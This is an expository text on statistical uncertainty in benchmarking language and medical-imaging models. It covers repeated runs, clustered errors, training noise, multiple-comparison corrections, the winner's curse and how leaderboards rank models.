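The simpler simulations leave out dependence between results, which is probably their most serious omission. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate apps through the screen, where evaluators may attempt each task setup only a few times. An agent with a 90% chance of success passes all three of three attempts 73% of the time, and the Wald interval then has zero width, so they use the Wilson interval for repeated attempts at one setup. For the whole benchmark, they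 resample tasks and setups as well as attempts, because tasks in the same app share menus and steps, and an agent tends to succeed or fail on them together.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for how language models behave in games, but its repeated trials share prompts and game histories. Resampling whole groups of trials made the intervals for individual models 4.1 times as wide at the median, and the interval for all models combined 7.6 times as wide.

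## Repeated runs and the variation that error bars leave out

Evaluators who repeat a real measurement usually reuse the same questions, so the spread of their scores leaves out the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. A simulation can include this variation by drawing new questions for every repetition. Whether an error bar should include it depends on the claim being made.

### One lead, two readings

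The claim can be about benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on these questions, or generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) defines these terms and tests 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

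In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model attempted every problem five times. With the more detailed of two prompts, Qwen-Turbo succeeded in 34.7% of its attempts and Qwen-Max in 30.9%.

| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Width of Qwen-Turbo's 95% interval | 1.9 points | 18.6 points |
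| Width of Qwen-Max's 95% interval | 3.0 points | 17.8 points |
| Qwen-Turbo's lead of 3.8 points | significant | not significant |

The lead in benchmark accuracy has a z-score above 4, so Qwen-Turbo is almost certainly better at these 99 problems, but it may not be better at similar ones. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the problems, using the same sample for both models each time, they could not establish which model was ahead.

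The noises that belong in the error bar follow from the claim:

| Claim | Question noise | Answer noise | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model is better on these questions | no | yes | no |
| This model is better on similar questions | yes | yes | no |
| This training method is better on these questions | no | yes | yes |
| This training method is better on similar questions | yes | yes | yes |

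The usual accuracy formula, √(p(1−p)/n), applies to the second row. NIST found that it makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, because it includes question noise. For the first row, an evaluator estimates pᵢ, the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and averages pᵢ(1−pᵢ) over the questions. For Qwen-Turbo this average is 0.011, and with 495 answers the standard error is √(0.011/495) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. The calculation requires at least two answers per question, since one correct answer doesn't show whether the model would get the question right again.

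### Narrow intervals from repeated runs

In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, an early study of repetition, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) gave six language models two tests on compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760. A typical question asked which way a person watching the sunset is facing. They ran most models up to 30 times and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the average of another equally long series of runs should fall. It is 1.41 times as wide as a confidence interval for the average, because the new series has its own error.

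A score from thousands of answers changes less between runs than a score from a hundred. On the large test, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo reached a prediction interval narrower than 0.01 within four runs. The small test generally took more runs, and 30 were not enough for two models at their default settings.

These intervals leave out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 0.84 on the small test, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.91 for its score on similar questions. That is 14 times as wide as the 0.01 interval that Blackwell and colleagues aimed for, and more runs would narrow it only slightly if the model answers most questions the same way each time.

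Their comparison of one model from two providers shows the difference between the two readings most clearly. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.833 through Microsoft's service and 0.840 through OpenAI's, over 90 runs each, with a p-value of 0.013. The gap is less than one question in a hundred. The result is good evidence that the two services did not behave identically, but it does not show that one version understands directions better.

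Blackwell and colleagues recommend setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed to reduce the number of runs needed. Those settings also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large test from 0.55 to 0.59. They make the score more repeatable, but the model then behaves differently than it does for most users, which supports Miller's advice not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise.

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, includes a worked example of repeated runs on HumanEval. Each run of the 164 problems produces one score, and the evaluator adds runs until the 95% interval for the average is at most 0.01 wide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 93.35% over 30 runs, and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 82.38% over 67. Gemini's lead was 11.0 points, with a 95% interval from 10.3 to 11.6.

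Ortin treats the two sets of run scores as independent samples, which is correct for a fixed set of problems because nothing links a particular Gemini run to a particular Qwen run. Ortin also states that the interval for each model's average applies only to these 164 problems. The comparison omits question noise, the variation that comes from the choice of problems, but we can estimate it roughly from the published figures. For Gemini, the accuracy formula gives a total standard error of 1.9 points for one run. The standard deviation between runs is 1.1 points, and subtracting the variances leaves about 1.6 points for the choice of problems. The same calculation gives 2.2 points for Qwen.

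If the noise from the choice of problems were unrelated between the two models, the lead would have a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval from about 5.7 to 16.3, eight times as wide as the published one. Both models answered the same problems, so the true interval is probably narrower. Gemini is ahead either way. But with the same number of runs, a lead of one point, which is fewer than two of the 164 problems, would also be significant under this protocol.

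Ortin could calculate the wider interval without new runs, because the experiment records which problems each model solved. Ortin would average each model's results on each problem across runs, then apply the paired standard error to the 164 differences. An analyst could not do this from a report that contains only whole-run scores.

### How much repetition reduces the error

Repetition does help with generalized accuracy, up to a limit. Zhou and colleagues measured that limit by calculating the correlation between runs on the same problem. A correlation of 1 means that a model always repeats its result on a problem, and 0 means that knowing the problem doesn't help to predict the result. The correlation, ρ, is also the share of a single run's variance that comes from question noise. Averaging R runs divides only the rest:

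standard error with R runs = standard error with one run × √(ρ + (1−ρ)/R)

After excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74.

| Correlation between runs | Reduction in standard error with five runs | With unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 32% | 42% |
| 0.59 | 18% | 23% |
| 0.74 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 2% |

The first row, included for comparison, corresponds to Miller's invented example, in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Results on the LeetCode problems varied much less between attempts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little answer noise to remove.

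Evaluators can also misuse repeated runs by counting every answer as a separate question. For Qwen-Turbo, treating the 495 answers as independent gives an interval 8.4 points wide, but the correct width is 1.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 18.6 points for generalized accuracy. For the typical model, the interval calculated this way was about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy and about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy. With correct intervals for generalized accuracy, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking could not be reliably ordered.

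Zhou and colleagues find that if new problems cost nothing, it is best to run each problem once and spend the whole budget on more problems. Based on their measurements, repeating runs is worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one answer, and five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much. They recommend two or three runs in a pilot, mainly to measure the correlation.

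These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably remove more noise at a higher temperature. The limit also applies to a single model's score. Repetition can reduce variation more in a paired comparison than in either score, since Wang found that answer noise is usually the larger part of the variation in a paired comparison.

The split can differ between two tasks with the same average score. In the NIST data, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore make more difference on the argument task.

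### Agents and unexpectedly large variation

Agents take many steps to complete a task, so a small early difference can make two attempts diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A temperature of 0 did not make the agents repeatable, and the standard deviation between runs was never lower at 0 than at the usual setting.

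One agent, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The accuracy formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, so about half of the variance is answer noise, which means a correlation of about 0.5. In five attempts, the agent would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time and 47.1% never. The other 37% would have mixed results, compared with about 20% in the LeetCode study, so repeated runs can remove more noise here.

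*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows the recommendations of Bjarnason and colleagues. It reports their calculation that evaluators need about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. Both numbers match a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, so they account only for answer noise. After 36 runs, an evaluator could detect a 1-point gain on these 500 tasks but might still not know whether it extends to other tasks.

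Results can also vary more than coin-flip statistics predict, which statisticians call overdispersion. Suppose a statistical model predicts that an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of many tasks, and the agent attempts every task ten times. If the prediction is right, the number of successes per task has a standard deviation of 1.6. If the true chances are instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average is still five successes, but the standard deviation doubles to 3.2.

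Buran and Čadek (*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, ICML workshop, 2026) found strong signs of overdispersion on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The Rasch model they started from predicts the chance of success from a single ability for each agent and a single difficulty for each task. A beta-binomial distribution, which lets the actual chance differ from that prediction, fitted the results much better. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The results of *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, also favour the beta-binomial by a wide margin.

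The extra variation could instead come from agents being better at some kinds of task than others. The Rasch model gives each agent only one ability, so it cannot represent an agent that is good at geometry and bad at counting. Such an agent would consistently do better than predicted on some tasks and worse on others. When two agents are compared, this is question noise that they do not share, so neither pairing nor more runs would remove it.

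### Questions that come in groups

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, and neither are answers to different questions about the same passage. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error. The analyst subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up these differences within each passage, and squares the totals. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of questions.

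Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and a model gets every question right on five passages and every question wrong on the others. Its average score is 0.50, so its score on each question differs from the average by 0.5, and within each passage these differences add up to 5 or −5. The squares of the ten passage totals sum to 250, so the clustered standard error is √250/100 = 0.16. The ordinary formula gives 0.05 because it treats all 100 questions as independent, when there are in effect only ten independent questions.

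Real benchmarks are less extreme. Miller measured both standard errors for Anthropic models on three of them:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error, in points | Clustered standard error, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

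For groups of equal size m, the ratio is √(1 + (m−1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between questions in the same group. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, so a ratio of 3.05 implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. Its 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions, has only three or four per passage and an implied correlation of about 0.1, so grouping barely matters there.

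The clustering correction can change whether a lead counts as significant. Suppose two models have the same standard error on DROP and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, so that the standard error of the lead equals that of one score. A two-point lead then has a z-score of 4.5 with the ordinary standard error and 1.5 with the clustered one. For a direct comparison, Miller applies the clustered formula to the question-level differences, because two models may struggle with the same passages, which cancels part of the effect. The correction does not apply to benchmark accuracy if the model answers each question separately, because the passages are fixed along with the questions.

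### Training noise

None of these error bars includes training noise, which evaluators can measure only by training the model again.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained one configuration of a Greek reasoning model with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. An ordinary error bar would have shown only the ±3.4 points of error from the choice of test items. Given the 4.4-point standard deviation between seeds, detecting the project's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method.

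Three runs give only a rough estimate of training noise, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores also don't look normally distributed. Two are almost identical, and the third, lower score came from a model that failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time. If a minority of training runs fail this way, a researcher with one run per method could easily mistake a failed run for a bad method.

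Results also vary between seeds in larger training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with eight seeds. Their benchmark accuracies varied greatly, even when the data stayed in the same order and only the models' starting values changed.

Medical imaging has some of the most systematic measurements. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected standard deviations between training runs from earlier studies. Underspecification means that models with similar validation scores can behave differently on new data because of chance events in training. Some of the values are:

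| Task | Test cases | Standard deviation, single models | Standard deviation, ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 97 | about 0.010 | not available |
| Outlining the prostate | 16 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Detecting pancreatic cancer | 188 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Detecting cancer in lymph nodes, 2D | 91 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Detecting cancer in lymph nodes, 3D | 91 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

(The outlining tasks use the Dice score, which is F1 calculated over the points of an image. The detection tasks use the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, which averages out part of the training noise.)

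Most of these values come from *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, in which Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2024) argue that published comparisons typically ignore this variation and so wrongly claim significance. *Random effects during training*, a source for the brain tumour value, trained one algorithm with 50 seeds on each of three outlining tasks.

To include training noise, Sanchez and colleagues add its variance for each model, δ², to the squared standard error of the lead:

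**standard error with training noise = √(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²)**

Adding test questions shrinks only the first term. If δ is 0.01 for both methods, a typical value in their collection, and each method is trained once, the standard error cannot fall below 0.014. A lead of 0.01 then has a z-score of at most 0.71, however large the test. In their simulations, researchers needed differences of more than 0.03 to be confident that the better-scoring method was really better.

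Suppose Models A and B were tested on 400 items instead of 200, with the same proportions of results, and each model always gave the same answer to a given item. The paired standard error of B's 0.040 lead would fall from 0.025 to 0.0176. Adding δ = 0.01 in quadrature for each model would raise the uncertainty to √(0.0176² + 0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.0226.

| Claim | Standard error of the lead | z-score | p-value |
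|---|---|---|---|
| Model B is better than Model A on similar items | 0.0176 | 2.27 | 0.02 |
| B's training method is better than A's | 0.0226 | 1.77 | 0.08 |

The lead is significant with question noise alone, but not once training noise is included. A user choosing between the two finished models can rely on the first row, because the models won't be trained again, but a researcher recommending B's training method needs the second row. If the researcher trained each model twice and the average lead stayed at 0.040, the training variance would halve and the z-score would rise to 1.98, just enough for significance. A test with about 570 items would also raise the z-score to about that level with one training run each.

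Under a one-standard-error rule, the lead would pass in both rows.

The formula may overstate the problem. Two training runs of one method often disagree about individual test cases, and on a small test these disagreements don't average out. They raise the measured δ, but the ordinary standard error already includes them, so adding δ² counts them twice. Sanchez and colleagues took their values from tests with fewer than 200 cases and expect less variation on larger ones.

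Question noise can also remain larger than the variation between runs. *Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation via Multi-Directional State-Space Modeling and Frequency-Aware Boundary Refinement* compares a new model for outlining skin lesions with an established one, U-Net, using three seeds and 400 test images. The new model's average lead was 0.0010, about as large as the standard deviation between seeds, and on one of the three seeds it scored below U-Net. Even after averaging over the seeds, the 95% interval from resampling the images ran from −0.0054 to 0.0070. Training with more seeds would hardly narrow that interval, because most of its width comes from having only 400 images.

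## Re-analyses of published comparisons and leaderboards

Researchers have also applied these methods to others' published results, often tables that rank many models. A table of ten models contains 45 pairs, and each pair is another chance to wrongly conclude that one model is better than the other.

### Many comparisons at once

Suppose all ten models are equally good and their scores have equal, independent errors. A threshold of one standard error of the difference declares a winner in 32% of such pairs, so the table will contain about 14 false winners on average (45 × 0.32). The other rules do as follows:

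| Rule for calling one model better | Average number of false winners in 45 pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Lead exceeds one model's standard error | 22 | over 99% |
| Lead exceeds the standard error of the difference | 14 | 99% |
| One-sigma error bars do not overlap | 7 | 92% |
| Difference is significant at the 0.05 level | 2.3 | 63% |
| 95% intervals do not overlap | 0.25 | 15% |
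| Difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 4% |

If the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false win at the 0.05 level would be 90%. Here it is 63% because the pairs share models. A model with a lucky score beats several others at once, so false wins tend to occur together.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0011, which means a z-score of at least 3.26. The correction keeps the chance of any false winner at or below 5%, but it lowers the power to detect a real gap of three standard errors from 85% to 40%.

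Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and loses less power. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted p-value may not be smaller than the one before it. Suppose a new model leads five rivals:

| p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 | 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 |
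| 0.011 | 0.055 | 4 × 0.011 = 0.044 |
| 0.015 | 0.075 | 3 × 0.015 = 0.045 |
| 0.030 | 0.150 | 2 × 0.030 = 0.060 |
| 0.200 | 1.000 | 1 × 0.200 = 0.200 |

Without a correction, four of the five leads are significant. The Bonferroni correction leaves one significant, and Holm's leaves three. Holm can relax the threshold after each pair that passes because that pair either has a real difference, so it can't be a false positive, or is already a false positive, in which case further ones don't change the chance of making at least one.

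The number of comparisons has to include every comparison the analyst looked at, even if the paper reports only a few. But a reader who decided in advance to compare two particular models doesn't need to correct for the rest of the table.

### Nine models on MMLU

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for significance tests and applies it to a table from Meta's Llama 3 report. The table gives nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The scores range from 69.4% to 89.9%. Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs of models with Holm's correction and found that three of the eight differences between adjacently ranked models were not significant.

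The question-level results are not public, so Chandrahas built a list of right and wrong answers for each model that matched its total, then compared the lists as if the models had taken separate tests. The three gaps are close to the limit. The table shows their uncorrected p-values from the formula for independent scores, and what they would be if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5:

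| Leader and runner-up | Lead in points | p-value, independent | Holm-adjusted, as published | p-value, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 | 0.065 | 0.0008 |
| Llama 3 70B, Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.0016 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.0020 |

Each of the three leads would be significant if tested alone. The adjusted p-values are identical because Holm's method does not let them decrease as the unadjusted p-values increase. The leads would also remain significant after the correction if the correlation were 0.5, or even 0.1. Mandujano Reyes found correlations of about 0.26 to 0.50 between models on MMLU-Pro, a similar benchmark.

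Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired test could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. The most likely number of such gaps is therefore zero, at least for similar questions from the same subjects. The one-standard-error rule would also have counted all eight gaps as significant, because the smallest z-score is about 2.2. Meta doesn't state in its table whether all nine scores come from the same test procedure, and no significance test can correct for differences in procedure.

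### Ranks when the subjects are a sample

The conclusions change if the 57 subjects are treated as a sample from a wider range of subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, studied 15 models on MMLU with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, or 570,000 answers per model. They calculated a confidence interval for each model's rank by counting significant differences. If three of the 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is 4 to 6.

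They tested the differences in three ways:

- **Every answer as a separate unit.** Each model had a single possible rank.
- **Prompt wordings as a sample.** The ranking was almost as clear, and it stayed so with only 57 wordings.
- **Subjects as a sample.** The intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth from the top.

The average lead is the same in all three analyses, and only its standard error changes. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the first analysis applies only to this set of answers. It also counts each question 100 times, so it overstates the precision of the lead even for new questions in the same subjects.

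Some of the clear ranks also reflect tiny differences. When the researchers required a lead of more than two percentage points, ranks overlapped in all three analyses. A one-standard-error rule would not have excluded these tiny differences, because the standard error is very small with 570,000 answers.

Individual subjects separated the models much less well. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three. The researchers call such subjects non-informative and try leaving them out. But an accuracy of 0.70 on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a subject may look uninformative because it has few questions.

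Bootstrapping ranks can give unreliable intervals when models are tied. A model tied for first and second place has two true ranks, and a correct interval must include both. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) reports simulations in which some models were exactly tied. Bootstrapped intervals contained the true ranks only about 66% of the time, compared with about 98% for intervals from Holm-corrected tests.

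### Medical imaging papers

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) re-examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation (outlining structures in images). More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed the others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test.

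The researchers calculated the probability that the second-best method in a paper was really at least as good as the best one. They could do this only for the 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers that reported a separate test set, its size, and the accuracy or Dice score of at least two methods.

Two other ingredients were usually missing, so the researchers estimated them from elsewhere:

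- **The standard deviation of the Dice scores.** They predicted it from the mean score, using a relationship from earlier work.
- **How far the two methods agreed.** For segmentation, they used a correlation of 0.67, the median among 19 methods in a public competition with ten tasks. For classification, they assumed that both methods were right on 67% of the images, the median from five kinds of network on 12 tasks.

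| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median test size | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

A typical segmentation paper illustrates where these figures come from. Sanchez and colleagues, who reproduced the analysis before adding training noise to it, inferred a standard deviation of about 0.197 for the Dice scores. With 62 images and a correlation of 0.67 between the two models' scores, the standard error of the lead is 0.197 × √(2 × 0.33/62) = 0.020. A lead of 0.01 then has a z-score of 0.49, and the probability of falsely claiming that the leading model is better is 31%. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, establishing a lead of this size would require a test set about ten times as large.

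The 5% limit corresponds to a z-score of 1.64, or a two-sided p-value of 0.10, so it is less strict than the conventional test. The papers above 30% have leads of at most about half the standard error of the difference, so more than half of the classification papers would fail even a one-standard-error rule.

The classification figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers assumed that both methods are right on 67% of the images, which is too low for accurate methods. If two methods are right on 90% and 89% of the images, they must both be right on at least 79%. In such cases the researchers used the nearest possible value, here 79%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real methods tend to fail on the same difficult images. With 500 images, the researchers' assumption gives a false-claim probability of 31%, while a correlation of 0.5 between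 the methods' errors gives 23%. A typical lead remains doubtful either way, but some papers with a probability just above the 5% limit would drop below it.

The researchers repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% in place of 67%, and the main conclusion held. But for accuracies above about 0.915, even 83% is below the lowest possible value, so this check doesn't cover the most accurate methods.

### Doubtful claims and false claims

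A claim with a 31% probability of being false is more likely to be true than false. In classification, 58% of papers have a false-claim probability between 30% and 50% (the maximum), 28% are between 5% and 30%, and 14% are below 5%. Averaging the lower and upper limits of these ranges, weighted by the published shares of papers, gives a rough estimate that 19% to 38% of claims are false. The same calculation for segmentation gives 9% to 23%.

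These estimates assume that, before the test, the new method was as likely to be worse as better. They also assume that authors didn't report only the most favourable of several results. Such selection would make more of the claims false. The re-analysis cannot show which claims are false. That would require new test images, or at least the results for each image. Authors who have those results can run the calculation on them in *Claims Reloaded*, an online tool from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where several of the researchers work. Reviewers can enter the figures that a paper reports.

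It is also unclear how far the shares apply to other papers. The 174 papers come from one conference in one year and are only half of the original sample, and the other half may be better or worse. Chandrahas suggests that the same test would show how many rank differences on any public leaderboard are noise, but the evidence is a single table chosen as a demonstration.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

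The top score in a table is biased upward even if every individual score is unbiased, because a model is more likely to finish first when its error is positive. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For equally good candidates, the average excess is:

| Number of candidates | Excess with independent errors, in standard errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
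| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |

Suppose a developer makes ten versions of Model A, all with a true F1 of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.031, and tests them on the same items. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the highest score will average 0.834. Model B's 0.84 would therefore be unsurprising if it were the highest of ten such attempts. The bias is smaller when the candidates differ in true quality, because the best one often scores highest without luck.

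A study of the leaderboard Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If those versions had been equally good and their scores independent, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. An ordinary error bar around the published score doesn't account for this bias.

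Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the same problem in the choice of prompts. They searched for good prompts for 11 open models, using two methods and four budgets, and evaluated the candidates on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value.

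Much of that excess probably comes from the choice of reference rather than luck. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights. Two prompts that score 0.30 and 0.20, for example, get weights of 52% and 48%. The best prompt should beat such an average even on new questions, and the paper acknowledges that the gap combines estimation error with a difference between reporting rules.

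In another comparison, which isolates luck better, Zhang and colleagues chose the best prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. The scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used all the questions for both steps. Some of this difference arises because prompts chosen using fewer questions are slightly worse. The winner's curse itself was therefore probably below one point, which is still as large as many published leads.

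The remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. The second score has the usual standard error but no upward bias, because it was not used to choose the winner.

### Tied groups in a German benchmark

Some benchmarks now report ties themselves. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on German-language tasks for public administration. They bootstrapped 95% intervals and counted a model as tied for first if its interval overlapped the top model's.

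| Task | Typical width of a 95% interval | Neighbours with separate intervals | Size of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.015 | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Question answering | 0.028 | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 0.037 | 1 of 38 | 7 |
| Overall | 0.016 | 6 of 38 | 10 |

GPT-4o Mini has the highest overall score, but nine other models are in the same group. For question answering, Dalerci and colleagues suggest choosing among the 16 top models by other criteria, such as energy use or transparency.

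The small number of separate neighbours is weak evidence of the benchmark's quality, because the models' scores are close together. The overall scores run from 0.43 to 0.70, so the average gap between neighbours is 0.007, less than half the width of an interval. Adding more models would make the average gap smaller.

Two overall scores must differ by about 0.016 for their intervals not to overlap, whereas a paired 95% test with a correlation of 0.5 would require a lead of only 0.008. But the top model is compared with 38 others, and a Bonferroni correction for all of these comparisons raises the required lead to 0.013. The top group of ten is therefore probably only a little too large. This grouping applies only to the datasets in the benchmark, because the bootstrap resamples the questions within each dataset and keeps the datasets fixed.

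The overall ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a re-evaluation of 296 comparisons in language processing, in which the choice of method, such as mean, median or pairwise wins, changed which system came out best in about 30% of cases. Error bars on a single average don't include this source of disagreement.

### How leaderboards turn uncertainty into ranks

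Arena asks voters to choose between pairs of anonymous answers. It gives each model a raw rank, based only on its score, and a rank spread, which runs from its best to its worst plausible rank. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank also counts every other model whose interval overlaps it. These are 95% intervals, as in the entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on 28 October 2026, on LLM Reference, a site that tracks leaderboards.

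Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026) copied Arena's table on 11 February 2026. Some of its rows were:

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1505 ± 10 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 9 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1486 ± 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Grok 4.1 (thinking) | 1475 ± 4 | 4 to 7 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1467 ± 4 | 4 to 9 |

The fourth and seventh models differ by eight points, and their intervals just touch. If their errors are independent, the lead has a z-score of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.006. The difference easily passes a one-standard-error rule and is also significant in an ordinary 95% test, but Arena's spreads still allow the seventh model a true rank of fourth.

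Arena uses an even stricter definition, under which two models tie if their rank spreads overlap. Grok 4.1 without thinking ranked eighth, with a spread from 5 to 10. A best rank of 5 means that four models' intervals lie entirely above its own, and the thinking version is one of those four. The two versions still count as tied, because the thinking version's spread, from 4 to 7, overlaps with that of the version without thinking.

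RISE, a research support service at the University of Basel, tests the difference directly. Its leaderboard marks a model with ≈ if the model's score differs from that of the first model in its group by no more than the 95% sampling error, which RISE estimates by resampling the inputs of each run. If a run has no results for individual inputs, the leaderboard uses ≈ for differences of at most 0.5 points. This threshold is the same for tests of any size, and on 200 items it equals a single item, far less than one standard error.

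For two scores with equal, independent errors, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Lead needed to separate two models, in standard errors of the difference |
|---|---|
| One-standard-error rule | 1 |
| RISE, with results for each input | about 1.96 |
| MÖVE | 2.77 |
| Arena | at least 2.77 |

EuroEval, a leaderboard for European languages, began as ScandEval, which used a different method. ScandEval's paper, *A Scandinavian Natural Language Understanding Benchmark*, describes training each model ten times and scoring each version on the test set and nine bootstrapped copies of it. The leaderboard showed the mean of these 100 scores with a 95% interval. The interval covers both training noise and question noise, which few leaderboards attempt, but its width depends on how the evaluator treats the 100 scores. The spread across bootstrapped copies is already a standard error, so dividing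 it by √100 would make that part of the error bar ten times too small.

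## Other criteria for calling one model better

The leaderboards' rules all compare a lead with its standard error. Other criteria depend on the probability that a model is better, whether its lead is large enough to matter, how often it would win again, or how bad a wrong choice would be. Model B leads Model A by 0.040, and the standard error of that lead is 0.042 if the errors are independent. The table shows how large B's lead on the same 200 items would have to be to meet each criterion.

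| Criterion | Lead required | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, when someone has to choose and switching is free | above 0 | choose B |
| 95% probability that B is better | 0.069 | 83%, not met |
| 95% probability that B is better by more than 0.01 | 0.079 | 76%, not met |
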